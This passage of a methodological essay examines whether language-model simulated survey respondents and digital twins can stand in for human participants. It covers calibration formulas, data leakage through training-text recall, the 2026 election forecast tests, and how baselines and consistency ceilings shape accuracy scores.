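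If the model's answers vary as much as people's do, the full correction helps only when the correlation between the two is above 0.5. In the example it is about 0.2, roughly what researchers have measured for digital twins of individual people. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the simulated answers a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average over the N cases − simulated average over the people asked)

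A weight of 0 leaves the model out, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. The weight that gives the estimate the lowest variance is Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f)), which the researcher can estimate from the people she asked. In the example it is about 0.2, so the estimate becomes 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.508. With the best weight and many simulated cases, the variance is that of the people alone multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between Y and f. At r = 0.2 this factor is 0.96, so the estimate from 200 people is as precise as one from about 208 people (200/0.96) without the model.

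The table shows how many people a sample of 200 would be equivalent to at other correlations, if there were unlimited simulated cases and the model's answers varied as much as people's.

| Correlation between model and people | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

A researcher who wants to halve the number of people she needs therefore needs a model whose predictions correlate at about 0.71 with people's answers. Simulating more answers won't make up for a weaker model, since a billion simulated answers at a correlation of 0.2 would still give her only the equivalent of 208 people. A different formula won't help much either. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) explain in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that when answers and predictions are both yes or no, no other method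 that is unbiased in large samples can gain more precision from the same predictions.

In small samples the weight is uncertain, because the researcher estimates it from the same few people. Mani and colleagues calculate that, for answers with a normal distribution, the weighted method improves on using the human data alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 with 200 people and 0.24 with 20. They also found that confidence intervals tend to be too narrow if the researcher uses the same people to set the weight and make the estimate. The researcher can avoid this by splitting the people into two halves and using each half to set the weight for the other, but this raises the threshold for 200 people to 0.10.

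### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the people asked are a random sample of the population that the simulated cases describe. Suppose the model overestimates support by 0.08 among students, who are a quarter of the population, and is right about everyone else. Its estimate for the whole population, 0.62, is then 0.02 too high, and true support is 0.60. If the 200 people are all students, the researcher will subtract 0.08 from the estimate for the whole population and get 0.54, which is 0.06 too low. Her confidence interval will not account for this error. Many psychologists recruit students or online volunteers, so the assumption often fails. A researcher can correct for this by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, but only if she knows the relevant ways in which her sample differs from the population.

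The human answers used to estimate the gap between the model and people must not be used to build the model. If the researcher picks the prompt that best matches her 200 people, she overfits to them and her correction will be too small. She should choose the prompt on one part of the human sample and estimate the gap on another.

Researchers can largely control these conditions, unlike a language model's errors. Calibration also removes much of the temptation to search for a convenient prompt, since after the correction every prompt gives an estimate of the same quantity. Ludwig and colleagues tested calibration on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained readers had already sorted by policy area. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the readers' labels for only 250 of them, and estimated how a bill's topic related to facts such as its sponsor's party. Confidence intervals from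 the models' labels alone often missed the true value, while about 95% of the corrected ones contained it, as they should. The corrected estimates were also more precise than those from the 250 readers' labels alone.

### How much researchers have gained

Predicting what a person will answer is harder than sorting bills, and the gains in precision have been smaller. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat human participants as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra, possibly informative observations. They combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were as precise as 11,275 human decisions at most, a gain of up to about 13%.

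Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried to recover three averages from large American surveys: people's daily calorie intake, how they compared their standard of living with their parents', and how well they thought Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. Using simulated answers alone, four methods were wrong by 35% to 86% on average. With 100 human answers and the best weight, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers, since adding the simulated ones made the estimates only 1% to 7% more precise, and at most 14% on any one question. With the full correction, the simulated answers made the estimates much less precise, equivalent to losing a third or more of the 100 people.

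The pattern is similar in experiments. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, used data from two experiments on whether making an option the default changes how many people choose it. Each experiment had 600 of the Twin-2K-500 participants. The estimated effect was about 4 percentage points for organ donation, too small to distinguish from zero, and 25 points for green energy. Each person had seen only one version of the choice, so the researchers also tried filling in the answer to the other version from that person's digital twin. With half of the answers coming from twins, the estimated effects became −28 and −20 points.

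Arbour and colleagues recommend a simpler approach: adding the twin's prediction to an ordinary regression of people's answers on the version they saw. The regression estimates how much weight to give the prediction, so a useless one gets almost none. This reduced the variance by 2% for organ donation and 14% for green energy, whereas the full correction raised it by 36% and 8%.

The predictions can also come from other sources, which often do better than language models. In an experiment on a large online platform, Arbour and colleagues reduced the variance by 15.5% using each user's past behaviour, but by only 1.3% using a language model's prediction. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) reports a similar result for averages from the US National Health Interview Survey. Using the best language model was equivalent to adding 2.6% more respondents, while using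 a conventional algorithm trained on earlier survey data was equivalent to adding 12.2% more.

Hullman and her co-authors expect better models to help, but only up to the human ceiling. They ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to correct the model would be "just as happy using human responses alone". At a correlation of 0.2, the researcher often would be. The 10,000 simulated answers in the example save eight interviews, or 40 dollars if each interview costs 5 dollars. The same 4% saving matters more in a national survey of 10,000 people, where it amounts to about 400 interviews. Arbour and colleagues think the adjustment requires so few resources that researchers should make it routinely.

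### When nobody can be asked

Calibration can't help a researcher who wants to know how the voters of 1950 would have answered a new question, or what people would do in an experiment too dangerous to run. Such cases are among the main attractions of simulation, so this is a serious limitation of calibration. But the lack of human data doesn't make the simulation more accurate. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* makes this point about experiments that compare two versions of a product. As a new version differs more from anything the company has tested, simulating users would save more, but the company has less reason to trust the result.

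Ludwig and colleagues argue that researchers cannot check a simulation by asking several models and trusting the answers on which they agree. Developers train different models on much of the same text, so the models tend to make the same mistakes. Ludwig and colleagues also ask researchers to consider whether human data are unobtainable or only inconvenient to collect. Legislators, for instance, are hard to recruit, but a researcher may be able to interview 30 of them. If the model's correlation with their answers were only 0.2, the simulated legislators would add almost no information to the 30 interviews.

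In the remaining cases, the position of Hullman and her co-authors implies that researchers should describe the simulation as exploratory. A historian could reasonably use simulated voters of 1950 to decide which archives to search, but not as evidence of what real voters thought.

### What a benchmark could still do

Supporters of shared benchmarks can object that researchers need a way to know in advance where simulation is worth trying. If a benchmark showed that a model predicts opinions about taxes well but generosity badly, a researcher could skip calibrating its predictions of generosity. This is compatible with the case for human data, because the benchmark helps researchers plan a study and does not replace its participants.

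Accuracy can be a misleading measure for such a benchmark. If 95% of people support a policy, a model that always predicts support is 95% accurate, but its correlation with people's answers is zero and it can't reduce the number of interviews needed. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) suggests asking whether simulated answers, even biased ones, contain any information about the human effect. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a model's value as a number of human respondents, so researchers can compare it with the cost of interviewing more people.

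*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes how to plan a survey using past results. The researchers take old questions that both people and a model have answered, and learn from the wording which kinds of question leave the most variation after the best correction of the model's answers. They then assign more people to new questions of those kinds. The usual rule is to assign people in proportion to the square root of the remaining variance, so a question with a variance of 0.16 gets twice as many people as one with a variance of 0.04. If the forecast is wrong, the survey is less precise than it could have been, but the estimates are still valid because people answer every question.

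That safeguard disappears if the researcher uses the benchmark score to justify collecting no human data, which is validate-then-simulate again. Calibration measures the model's errors on the new question, so researchers don't have to assume that they resemble its errors on old ones. It also produces fresh human answers paired with the model's predictions, which the benchmark needs. Hullman and her co-authors would like laboratories to report how they used simulation to choose a design, along with the human results that followed, so that others can see how often the designs that did best in simulation also worked with people.

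## Whether a language model can be tested on data it has not seen

A researcher who fits a regression chooses the data it learns from, so she knows the rest is new to it. A language model's developer chooses its training text, an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and usually doesn't publish a list of the contents. The web includes polling reports, journal articles and some complete survey datasets. If the researcher holds back half of the answers to a 2019 survey and has the model predict them, its training text may already include a newspaper report of the results.

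Overlap between a language model's training text and the test data can change which model wins a benchmark. Suppose a language model repeats the published result for 30 questions out of 100 and misses the other 70 by 10 points on average. Its average error is 7 points, so it beats a regression that misses every question by 8 points, although the regression would do better on new questions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan therefore treat a forecast with a language model as valid only if the model's training text does not overlap with the test data.

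### Recall and general knowledge

Suppose a researcher uses a language model to simulate a 2019 poll in which 61% of adults supported a ban on plastic bags. If the model's training text included the result, it may simply repeat that figure. Its score on this question would then not be evidence of how it will do on the next one.

The training text might instead have included a similar poll from 2018, in which 58% supported a ban. If the model returns 58%, the researcher could have done as well by looking up the older poll. Whether this makes the test unfair depends on what she wants the model for. If she plans to use it on subjects that pollsters ask about every year, its training text will include similar polls on those too, and the score is a reasonable guide. If she plans to use it on subjects nobody has polled, the score overestimates how accurate it will be.

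A model might also have no information about plastic bags but predict from the persona that a young city-dweller who cares about the environment would favour a ban. Simulation is supposed to use this kind of general knowledge, as a regression does when it predicts a new person's answer from earlier people's answers.

A score usually mixes all of these, and giving the model a persona doesn't separate them. The model probably has no record of how a particular respondent answered, but if it can recall that 61% of the country supported the ban, it can make about 61% of its personas support it.

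### Evidence of recall

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that language models could reproduce the exact values of major economic indicators from before the training cut-off, the date after which the developer added nothing to the training text. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not stop it from using later information. Hiding names in a text was not reliable either, because the models could often work out the hidden names from small clues. So a researcher can't turn data from before the cut-off into unseen data by changing the prompt.

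In *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (2025), the pollster G. Elliott Morris cites a 2024 study in which a language model filled in survey answers for the 2020 presidential election. The model's state results correlated with the real ones at above 0.9, and it picked the right winner. But the 2020 results had been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Even if it did not recall them, the correlation would be weak evidence, because most states vote in much the same way from one election to the next.

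One way to check for recall is to compare a model's accuracy on data from before and after its training cut-off. If accuracy drops, the model may have recalled the older data, or the newer questions may be harder. If accuracy doesn't drop, as with the unpublished experiments in Hewitt and colleagues' study, the earlier success probably didn't come from recall.

### Testing on later answers

The safest test data are answers that nobody had given when the model made its predictions, because they can't have been in its training text. This holds even if the developer discloses nothing about that text. The main drawback is that later models may have been trained on the answers. The 2026 midterm elections, for example, are a clean test only for predictions made before November 2026, so researchers will need other events to compare the next generation of models with the current ones.

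A later outcome can also be easy to predict from earlier material. By the autumn of 2026, pollsters had been asking Americans about the midterms for more than a year, so a model could have forecast the vote by repeating recent polls.

Researchers who can't wait for new events can choose a model that is older than their data. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) simulates how people voted in the American election of 2016 and the German election of 2017, but notes that both datasets might have leaked into the models. It therefore adds a survey on the German election of 2025. The Llama 3 models came out before that survey began, and the training data of another model, OLMo, was already public. A release date is better evidence than a stated cut-off, because nobody can add text to a copy of a model that people have already downloaded. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, researchers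 have to trust the stated cut-off and trust that the developer hasn't updated the model since. However, downloadable models are usually less capable than the best models, so results from them may not hold for the best ones.

Researchers also use "cut-off" for the date that divides the earlier answers in a persona from the later ones it has to predict. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* uses data from the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households. It builds personas from people's answers before 2023 and tests them on the same people's "post-cutoff" answers from 2023 and 2024. But the models that made the predictions, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all came out after people had given those answers, so the test does not rule out leakage from the training text.

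Leakage of individual answers is still unlikely here, because researchers must register with an archive to download the LISS data and are not allowed to share it. Averages in published articles are a more likely source of leakage. With no information about the respondent, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers to the panel's regular questionnaires, and some of those matches could come from such articles. Adding the person's background raised this to 50.7%, and adding their earlier answers raised it to 53.1%. These personas were more useful for groups, bringing the distribution of GPT-5.4's answers about 42% closer to the human one on a standard measure of distance. The gain for individuals is small, but it is hard to attribute to recall.

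### Unpublished studies and new questions

Unpublished experiments are the second-best test of a language model, after experiments that nobody has run yet. A model may still have seen their results, because researchers often present results at conferences or post a draft long before a journal accepts the paper. A public registration made before the experiment contains no results, but it usually states the effect the researchers expect. A model that repeats this expectation will get the direction right whenever the researchers do. Releasing a benchmark made of unpublished studies also makes those studies public.

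A researcher has more control if she writes new questions, puts them to real people, keeps the answers private and compares them with a simulation. She can do the same with experiments by inventing new games. But a newly worded question may still cover a familiar subject, as a new question about abortion is close to thousands of old ones. If she asks about something obscure instead, she may be testing whether the model can reproduce the guesses of people with no opinion.

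Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people, has tested language models on new questions in several studies. Morris wrote the first with its data team. They built a persona for each of 1,500 adults who had answered a Verasight survey, and had several OpenAI models answer in their place. The best model, GPT-4o mini, was off by about 4 points on average on approval of President Trump. They then asked the models a question from a recent debate about housing, whether the law should limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes.

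| Answer | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The missing "don't know" answers explain only part of the error. Among real people who had an opinion, 39% wanted to limit the rules, whereas in the simulation a majority did.

The follow-up, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), used GPT-5 and added records of whether each person had voted and their view of Trump's tariffs. The simulation was still off by 11.3 points on immigration opinion. The set-up that most accurately estimated how people would vote for Congress, within one point of the survey, was the least accurate on Trump's approval.

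For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff invited other pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which made it harder for Verasight to pick ones that suited its argument. They put the questions to 2,000 adults and a matching simulated sample. The average error over 305 possible answers was 14.5 points.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes a method called THESEUS, which starts with 1,000 adults from census records. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews give each adult a likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and source of news. GPT-5.4 then reasons about each person and estimates the probability that they would choose each answer. On 16 test questions, the method's average error was 6.6 points.

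| Question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Whether the military operation in Iran was a good use of taxes | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| How to balance taxes, spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The errors of about 2 points are close to what a second real poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. Recall of old polls may explain some of the results, since pollsters had asked about Trump's approval thousands of times and the strike in Venezuela happened after the model's training. But it doesn't explain why the model missed statehood for Washington, an old issue, by more than it missed the operation in Iran. The two easiest questions are also the most partisan. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in answers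 to them, and THESEUS supplies all three. A regression on the same facts, which cannot recall old polls, might have done as well.

Two features of the test probably made THESEUS look slightly better than it is. The researchers compared several versions of the method on the same 16 questions, and they took the real answers from the same interviews that supplied the simulated people's traits. They describe the project as an attempt to make the strongest case for simulation, so neither choice seems designed to make simulation fail.

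### Web access

A model whose training ended before the test data appeared can still find the answers if it can search the web. Some advocates want simulated people to do this. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center describes simulated respondents that query Google, news sites or Reddit before answering, much as real people follow the news. This could help with recent events, but if a researcher tests the model on a survey that has already been published, the search may return that survey.

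An optional step in THESEUS shows how easily a model could see the results it is being tested on. The model is told to do "deep research" on a question and estimate what share of the population would give each answer. The method then shifts every simulated person's answers so that the total moves halfway towards that estimate. Morris and colleagues found that this helped most on difficult questions, including those about recent events, but acknowledge that it makes the result part simulation and part forecast. If the model can read the web during this step, its forecast may include the result it is supposed to predict. Giving each simulated person a summary of the news made most answers worse, because it moved everyone towards the same view.

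A researcher can turn off a model's web search in her own tests. Benchmark organisers would have to check that entrants had done the same, which is difficult if the models run on a developer's servers. It is simpler to collect every prediction before the human answers exist, as Verasight did for the 2026 midterms.

### The 2026 Senate forecasts

In November 2026, Morris, Leff and Enns published Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a test on 14 competitive races. They started from a table with 21 million cells, each giving the number of people with one combination of characteristics. They adjusted the table to match the results of the 2024 election and the Pew Research Center's national figures for party identification in 2026, then drew 1,000 personas from it for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for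 each side, and these estimates were combined into a forecast for each state.

The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with the polling averages of the same day. They measured error on the margin between the two main parties, so if a forecast had the Republican ahead by 2 points and the Democrat won by 4, the error was 6 points. They summarized the errors by the square root of the mean squared error (the root-mean-square error).

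| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in favour of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error after removing that average | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared root-mean-square error equals the squared average error plus the variance of the errors.

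The simulated voters also differed from each other in the right directions, and their estimates for groups such as age or party had a correlation of 0.79 with a large survey of actual voters. But the differences between groups were too small, and the errors were largest for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. The Pew report on simulated samples found exaggerated differences instead, so the direction of this error seems to depend on how researchers build the simulation.

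Verasight scored both methods on the returns of 5 November, two days after the election. *2026 Election Results* (Scott, 2026) listed two Senate races, Alaska and Mississippi, as uncalled that evening, with Democrats ahead in both. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats ended with 56 seats, which means they won both races, so the number of winners each method called correctly should not have changed. The margins may have changed, but if late votes moved every margin one point towards the Democrats, the errors would be about 9.0 for the simulation and 7.0 for the polls, which leaves the comparison much the same.

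### How much 14 races can show

The simulation was less accurate in this election, but there is only weak evidence that it is less accurate in general. One more correct winner out of 14 could easily be luck, and so could the difference between 6.0 and 5.1 points in the third row of the table. On a standard test for comparing the spread of paired errors, the difference in points would be statistically significant only if the two methods' errors had a correlation of about 0.97, meaning they missed in almost the same way in every state.

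The other difference is the average error, for which the 14 races provide much less evidence than 14 separate tests would, because polls tend to miss in the same direction across the country. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), Morris finds that Democrats beat their final polling averages in 18 of 22 Senate races with nearly complete counts. He mostly blames pollsters' guesses about who would vote. A mistake like that affects every state at once, so one election provides only one example of it.

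The same method could have tied with the polls in a different year, because the ranking depends heavily on the direction of the polls' error. The simulated forecasts were on average 1.9 points more Republican than the polls, which hurt them in 2026 because the polls were already too Republican. According to Morris, polls had not understated Democrats overall since 2012. If the polls had instead been 3.8 points too Democratic, and everything else about the two sets of forecasts had stayed the same, the simulation would have been only 1.9 points too Democratic, and its root-mean-square error would have been 6.3 against the polls' 6.4.

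Simulating more voters would probably not help, since THESEUS was hardly more accurate with 5,000 simulated people than with 500. Combining models may not help much either. When Morris and colleagues averaged answers from GPT and Claude, the error hardly changed. 50+1, which publishes polling averages, gives this as a reason for leaving out simulated polls. Averaging real polls works because pollsters make partly different mistakes.

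It is also unclear how much GPT-6 Sol contributed. The table of personas already reflected how people voted in 2024, so a simple forecast could have taken each state's 2024 margin and added the same national swing to all of them. If that had done as well as the simulation, the language model would have added nothing. Past state results, fundraising and the national mood were also available, and in *Polls and "fundamentals" basically agree about the blue wave* (2026), published a few days after the forecasts were due, Morris found that they pointed to much the same outcome as the polls. Comparing the simulation only with polls can show whether it is a good substitute for them, but not whether it improves on a simple calculation.

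Human polls also vary widely in accuracy. Stevenson compared the final surveys of five pollsters in six Senate races. The New York Times and Siena College missed the margin by 2.1 points on average, while Emerson, which had surveyed four of the six, missed by 7.2. These polls were taken much closer to the election than Verasight's forecasts, and the average miss is usually smaller than the root-mean-square error for the same data. Still, a company deciding whether to replace its pollster would need to know how accurate that pollster is.

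Verasight sells the alternative to simulated polls, so it has a commercial reason to want them to fail. After the election, it advertised that national polls using its data had come closer to the House result than the polling averages. Morris also runs a regular poll with the company. The forecasts were frozen in advance, so nobody could adjust them to look bad once the votes were in. Commercial interest could still have affected the design, and another team might have built a better simulator.

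### A House forecast that missed the other way

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) built a different simulator for the same election, described in *Polling Without People*. They gave their personas invented biographies and memories of major events, and gave some of them recent news. Each persona then worked through a series of steps modelled on how psychologists think people answer survey questions. The researchers used a statistical model to turn the answers into estimates for each House district and the whole country.

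The result was a national Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic facts had put the Democrats' margin below the polling average, and the additions raised it well above. Jonaitis and colleagues conclude that their method still leans left, and say that their comparisons do not establish how accurately it predicts.

By 13 November, with counting still under way, Morris expected the Democrats to win the national House vote by about 14 points. By that estimate, the simulation was 4.7 points too Democratic and the polling average was 5.3 points too Republican. Compared with the polls, the simulation had looked wrong by 10 points, more than twice its error in the election. One number can be close by luck, so this doesn't show that the method is good, but it does show the danger of treating a poll as the correct answer when polls have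 their own errors. A simulator that copied the polls perfectly would have scored better on most benchmarks but predicted the vote less accurately.

The two simulations also missed in opposite directions, one in Senate races and the other in the House vote, so it is hard to tell from them whether language models favour either party in forecasts. Researchers' choices about personas, news and turnout seem to matter at least as much as any such bias.

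### A more decisive test

Elections are attractive tests because most people accept the result, but they are too rare to settle the question. Suppose simulations are on average 2 points less accurate than polls, and this difference varies between elections with a standard deviation of 4 points. Researchers would need about 32 elections to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At one national election every two years, that would take more than 60 years.

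A survey on many subjects would be much quicker. If the difference in accuracy varied more between questions, with a standard deviation of 8 points, about 125 questions would be enough to detect the same 2-point gap, as long as the errors on different questions were largely independent. Twenty questions about Trump would provide little more information than one, because the errors on them would be closely related. The organisers could list the subjects they care about, draw some at random and write questions on them. Before anyone answered the survey, each entrant would submit its predictions, along with the exact model, prompt and data it had used. The organisers would then survey a large random sample and score all the entrants on the same day.

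Researchers have begun to use parts of this design. Verasight simulated answers to several questions in the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before its results came out. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test and cites a benchmark that collects predictions of a megastudy's results before they are public.

The organisers could also measure recall by adding old questions with published answers. A drop in accuracy from old to new questions would not by itself measure recall, because the new ones may be harder. A regression with no access to published polls can be used to estimate how much harder they are. Suppose its average error rises from 5 points on the old questions to 6 on the new ones, while a language model's rises from 3 to 7. The difficulty of the new questions then accounts for about 1 point of the model's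 4-point rise. The other 3 points are an estimate of what the model gained from having the old answers, or close ones, in its training text. This estimate is rough because the added difficulty may not be the same for a regression as for a language model.

Running each language model with and without web search would show how much of its accuracy depends on looking up information during the test. The organisers would have to collect both sets of predictions before the survey began and write new questions for the next round, since the answers to the old ones would soon be on the web.

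## Which baselines, ceilings and scores make the comparison fair

Even when organisers collect every prediction before anyone answers the survey, they still have to choose a measure of error, a baseline for the bottom of the scale and a human ceiling for the top. These choices can make the same predictions look excellent or nearly useless, as the largest test of digital twins shows.

### Digital twins on new questions

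For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues recruited 2,058 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person answered 500 questions over several weeks, mostly about personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The researchers held back 88 questions, which came from 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement and a study of shopping decisions. They gave a language model each person's other answers and had it predict the 88 they had held back. Participants answered those 88 questions again two to four weeks after the first time.

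In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The researchers preregistered every study, with 164 outcomes in total, and used some unpublished materials. For each participant, they gave GPT-4.1 everything the person had said in the first project, about 128,000 characters, and then asked it the new questions.

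Their first score is individual-level accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / length of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers averaged this over participants and then over outcomes. Their second score is the correlation, across participants, between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. It is high when people who gave higher answers have twins that gave higher answers.

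They also scored three baselines: personas with only 14 demographic facts, an "empty persona" whose prompt was the same for everybody, and random answers.

| | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins built from hundreds of answers about a person's character and abilities were no more accurate than personas built from 14 demographic facts, since the difference of 0.002 is well within chance. The answers did improve correlation, which was about a third higher for the twins than for the demographic personas. Even the twins' correlation was low, and Peng and colleagues compare it with the correlation between height and intelligence.

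Some of that 0.197 may have nothing to do with the person. The empty persona contains no information about anybody, yet its correlation was 0.080 rather than zero, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's answers changed with the version as people's did. The twins saw the same versions and would have gained in the same way.

The researchers also tried other settings and other models, including GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and Centaur. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero. Stronger models have come out since, but the twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews hardly improved between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, so a newer model may not raise the correlation much.

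### Percentages of human consistency

Companies and researchers often report a twin's accuracy as a share of how consistently people repeat their own answers. In the first project, the twins' accuracy on the 88 questions was 71.72%. People's second answers, scored against their first in the same way, had an accuracy of 81.72%. Dividing the twins' accuracy by people's gives about 88%, the figure in the conclusion of the journal version, *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Park and colleagues' 85% is the same kind of ratio.

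A score of 88% of human consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers had an accuracy of 59.17%, which is 72% of human consistency. Random guessing does this well because it is hard to be completely wrong on most scales. Suppose people answer on a slider from 0 to 1 and each guess is a random point on it. If a person's answer is at one end, the guess will be 0.5 away on average, for an accuracy of 0.5. If the answer is in the middle, the guess will be 0.25 away on average, for an accuracy of 0.75. Average accuracy on a slider therefore falls below 0.5 only if the predictions are worse than random, so most of the range from 0% to 88% is never used.

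A fairer figure counts only the improvement over a baseline, as the completeness measure for economic theories does. On the 88 questions, the twins closed (71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17), or 56%, of the gap between random answers and people's own second answers.

The choice of baseline matters even more for the 19 new studies. The closest human ceiling for them is the same 0.817, but it comes from the older questions, and people may be more or less consistent on the new ones.

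| How to express the twins' accuracy of 0.748 | Result |
|---|---|
| As a share of human consistency | 92% |
| As a share of the gap between random answers and human consistency | 63% |
| As a share of the gap between the empty persona and human consistency | 17% |
| As a share of the gap between demographic personas and human consistency | 3% |

All four figures are correct, and a company selling twins could honestly advertise the first. The right baseline is whatever the user would do without the model. Nobody would fill in a survey at random, so beating random answers shows only that the model has some predictive power. For a market researcher who already has demographic personas and is considering paying for long interviews to improve them, the last row gives the relevant comparison.

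A baseline that uses real answers is harder to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests whether language models predict individual answers better than a naive predictor that uses only what is known about a person's demographic group. If 70% of young women in the sample say yes, the predictor says yes for every young woman. This predictor is easy to compute, but not everyone can use it because it needs some human data on the question. For users who have that data, a simulator that predicts less accurately adds nothing.

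### Whether the ceiling is a ceiling

People's consistency with themselves is a useful reference point, but a good model could exceed it. Suppose a woman answers the same yes-or-no question many times and says yes nine times out of ten. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time, or about 110% of her own consistency. The model scores higher because its prediction doesn't vary, while her second answer varies as much as her first.

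The same is true of scales. If each of a person's answers scatters around a stable opinion, the gap between two answers includes the scatter of both, while the gap between one answer and the stable opinion includes the scatter of only one. If the scatter is bell-shaped, the second gap is smaller on average by a factor of √2. People's second answers missed their first by an average of 18.3% of the scale, so a model that had learned everybody's stable opinion would miss by about 12.9%, giving it an accuracy of 0.871. With that as the ceiling, the twins' score in the table above would be 49% instead of 63%.

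When a model is scored by correlation, its ceiling is the square root of the correlation between people's first and second answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a test of language models as survey respondents, pools published studies and puts this correlation between people's answers at 0.78 for questionnaire scores. A model's correlation with one set of such scores could therefore reach about 0.88 at most.

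Measured consistency can also overstate how predictable people are. They may remember what they said a few weeks earlier and repeat it. The 2,058 participants who returned for all four rounds, out of 2,509 who completed the first, may also be more careful than the average person.

The information in the persona sets another kind of ceiling. However consistent people are, their answers to a personality test may be of little use in predicting whether they will share a news story. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the twin study, estimates this limit using XGBoost trained on the same material. XGBoost is a widely used algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike the twins, it learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even with 650 of these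 participants, its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29.

The twins' correlation of about 0.2 is poor against a possible 0.88 but fairly good against 0.29, particularly as the twins had no human answers to the question. Both comparisons are useful. The second suggests that a better language model could gain only a little from these personas and that large improvements would need different information about people, although another algorithm might extract more than XGBoost did.

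### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

The long personas improved the correlation but left accuracy unchanged. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people of similar background who rate how much they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Twins built from demographic facts both answer 3, while twins built from the full record answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, so accuracy is 0.833 for both pairs, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

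Real data on that question showed the same pattern. Adding the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy went from 0.892 to 0.907, which Peng and colleagues call virtually unchanged. Their accuracy measure makes the change look smaller than it was, since the average error fell by about one seventh, from 10.8% of the scale to 9.3%.

A short calculation shows why accuracy barely responds to weak information. Suppose people's answers to a question follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. A model that predicts the average for everybody will miss by 0.80s on average. If the model has some information about each person, and its best use of that information gives predictions with a correlation of r with the answers, then

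average miss = 0.80s × √(1 − r²)

At r = 0.2, √(1 − r²) is 0.98, so the model's predictions miss by only 2% less than the plain average does. At r = 0.5 they miss by 13% less, and at r = 0.9 by 56% less. Going from the demographic personas' correlation of 0.145 to the twins' 0.197 should reduce the average miss by about 1%. The actual reduction, from 25.4% to 25.2% of the scale, is close to that. The finding that twins are no more accurate than demographic personas is therefore roughly what a correlation of 0.2 implies, and less of a separate failure than it appears.

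Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size. A charity deciding whom to phone first could use digital twins whose predictions were all three points too high, but a pollster using them to estimate the average would be three points off.

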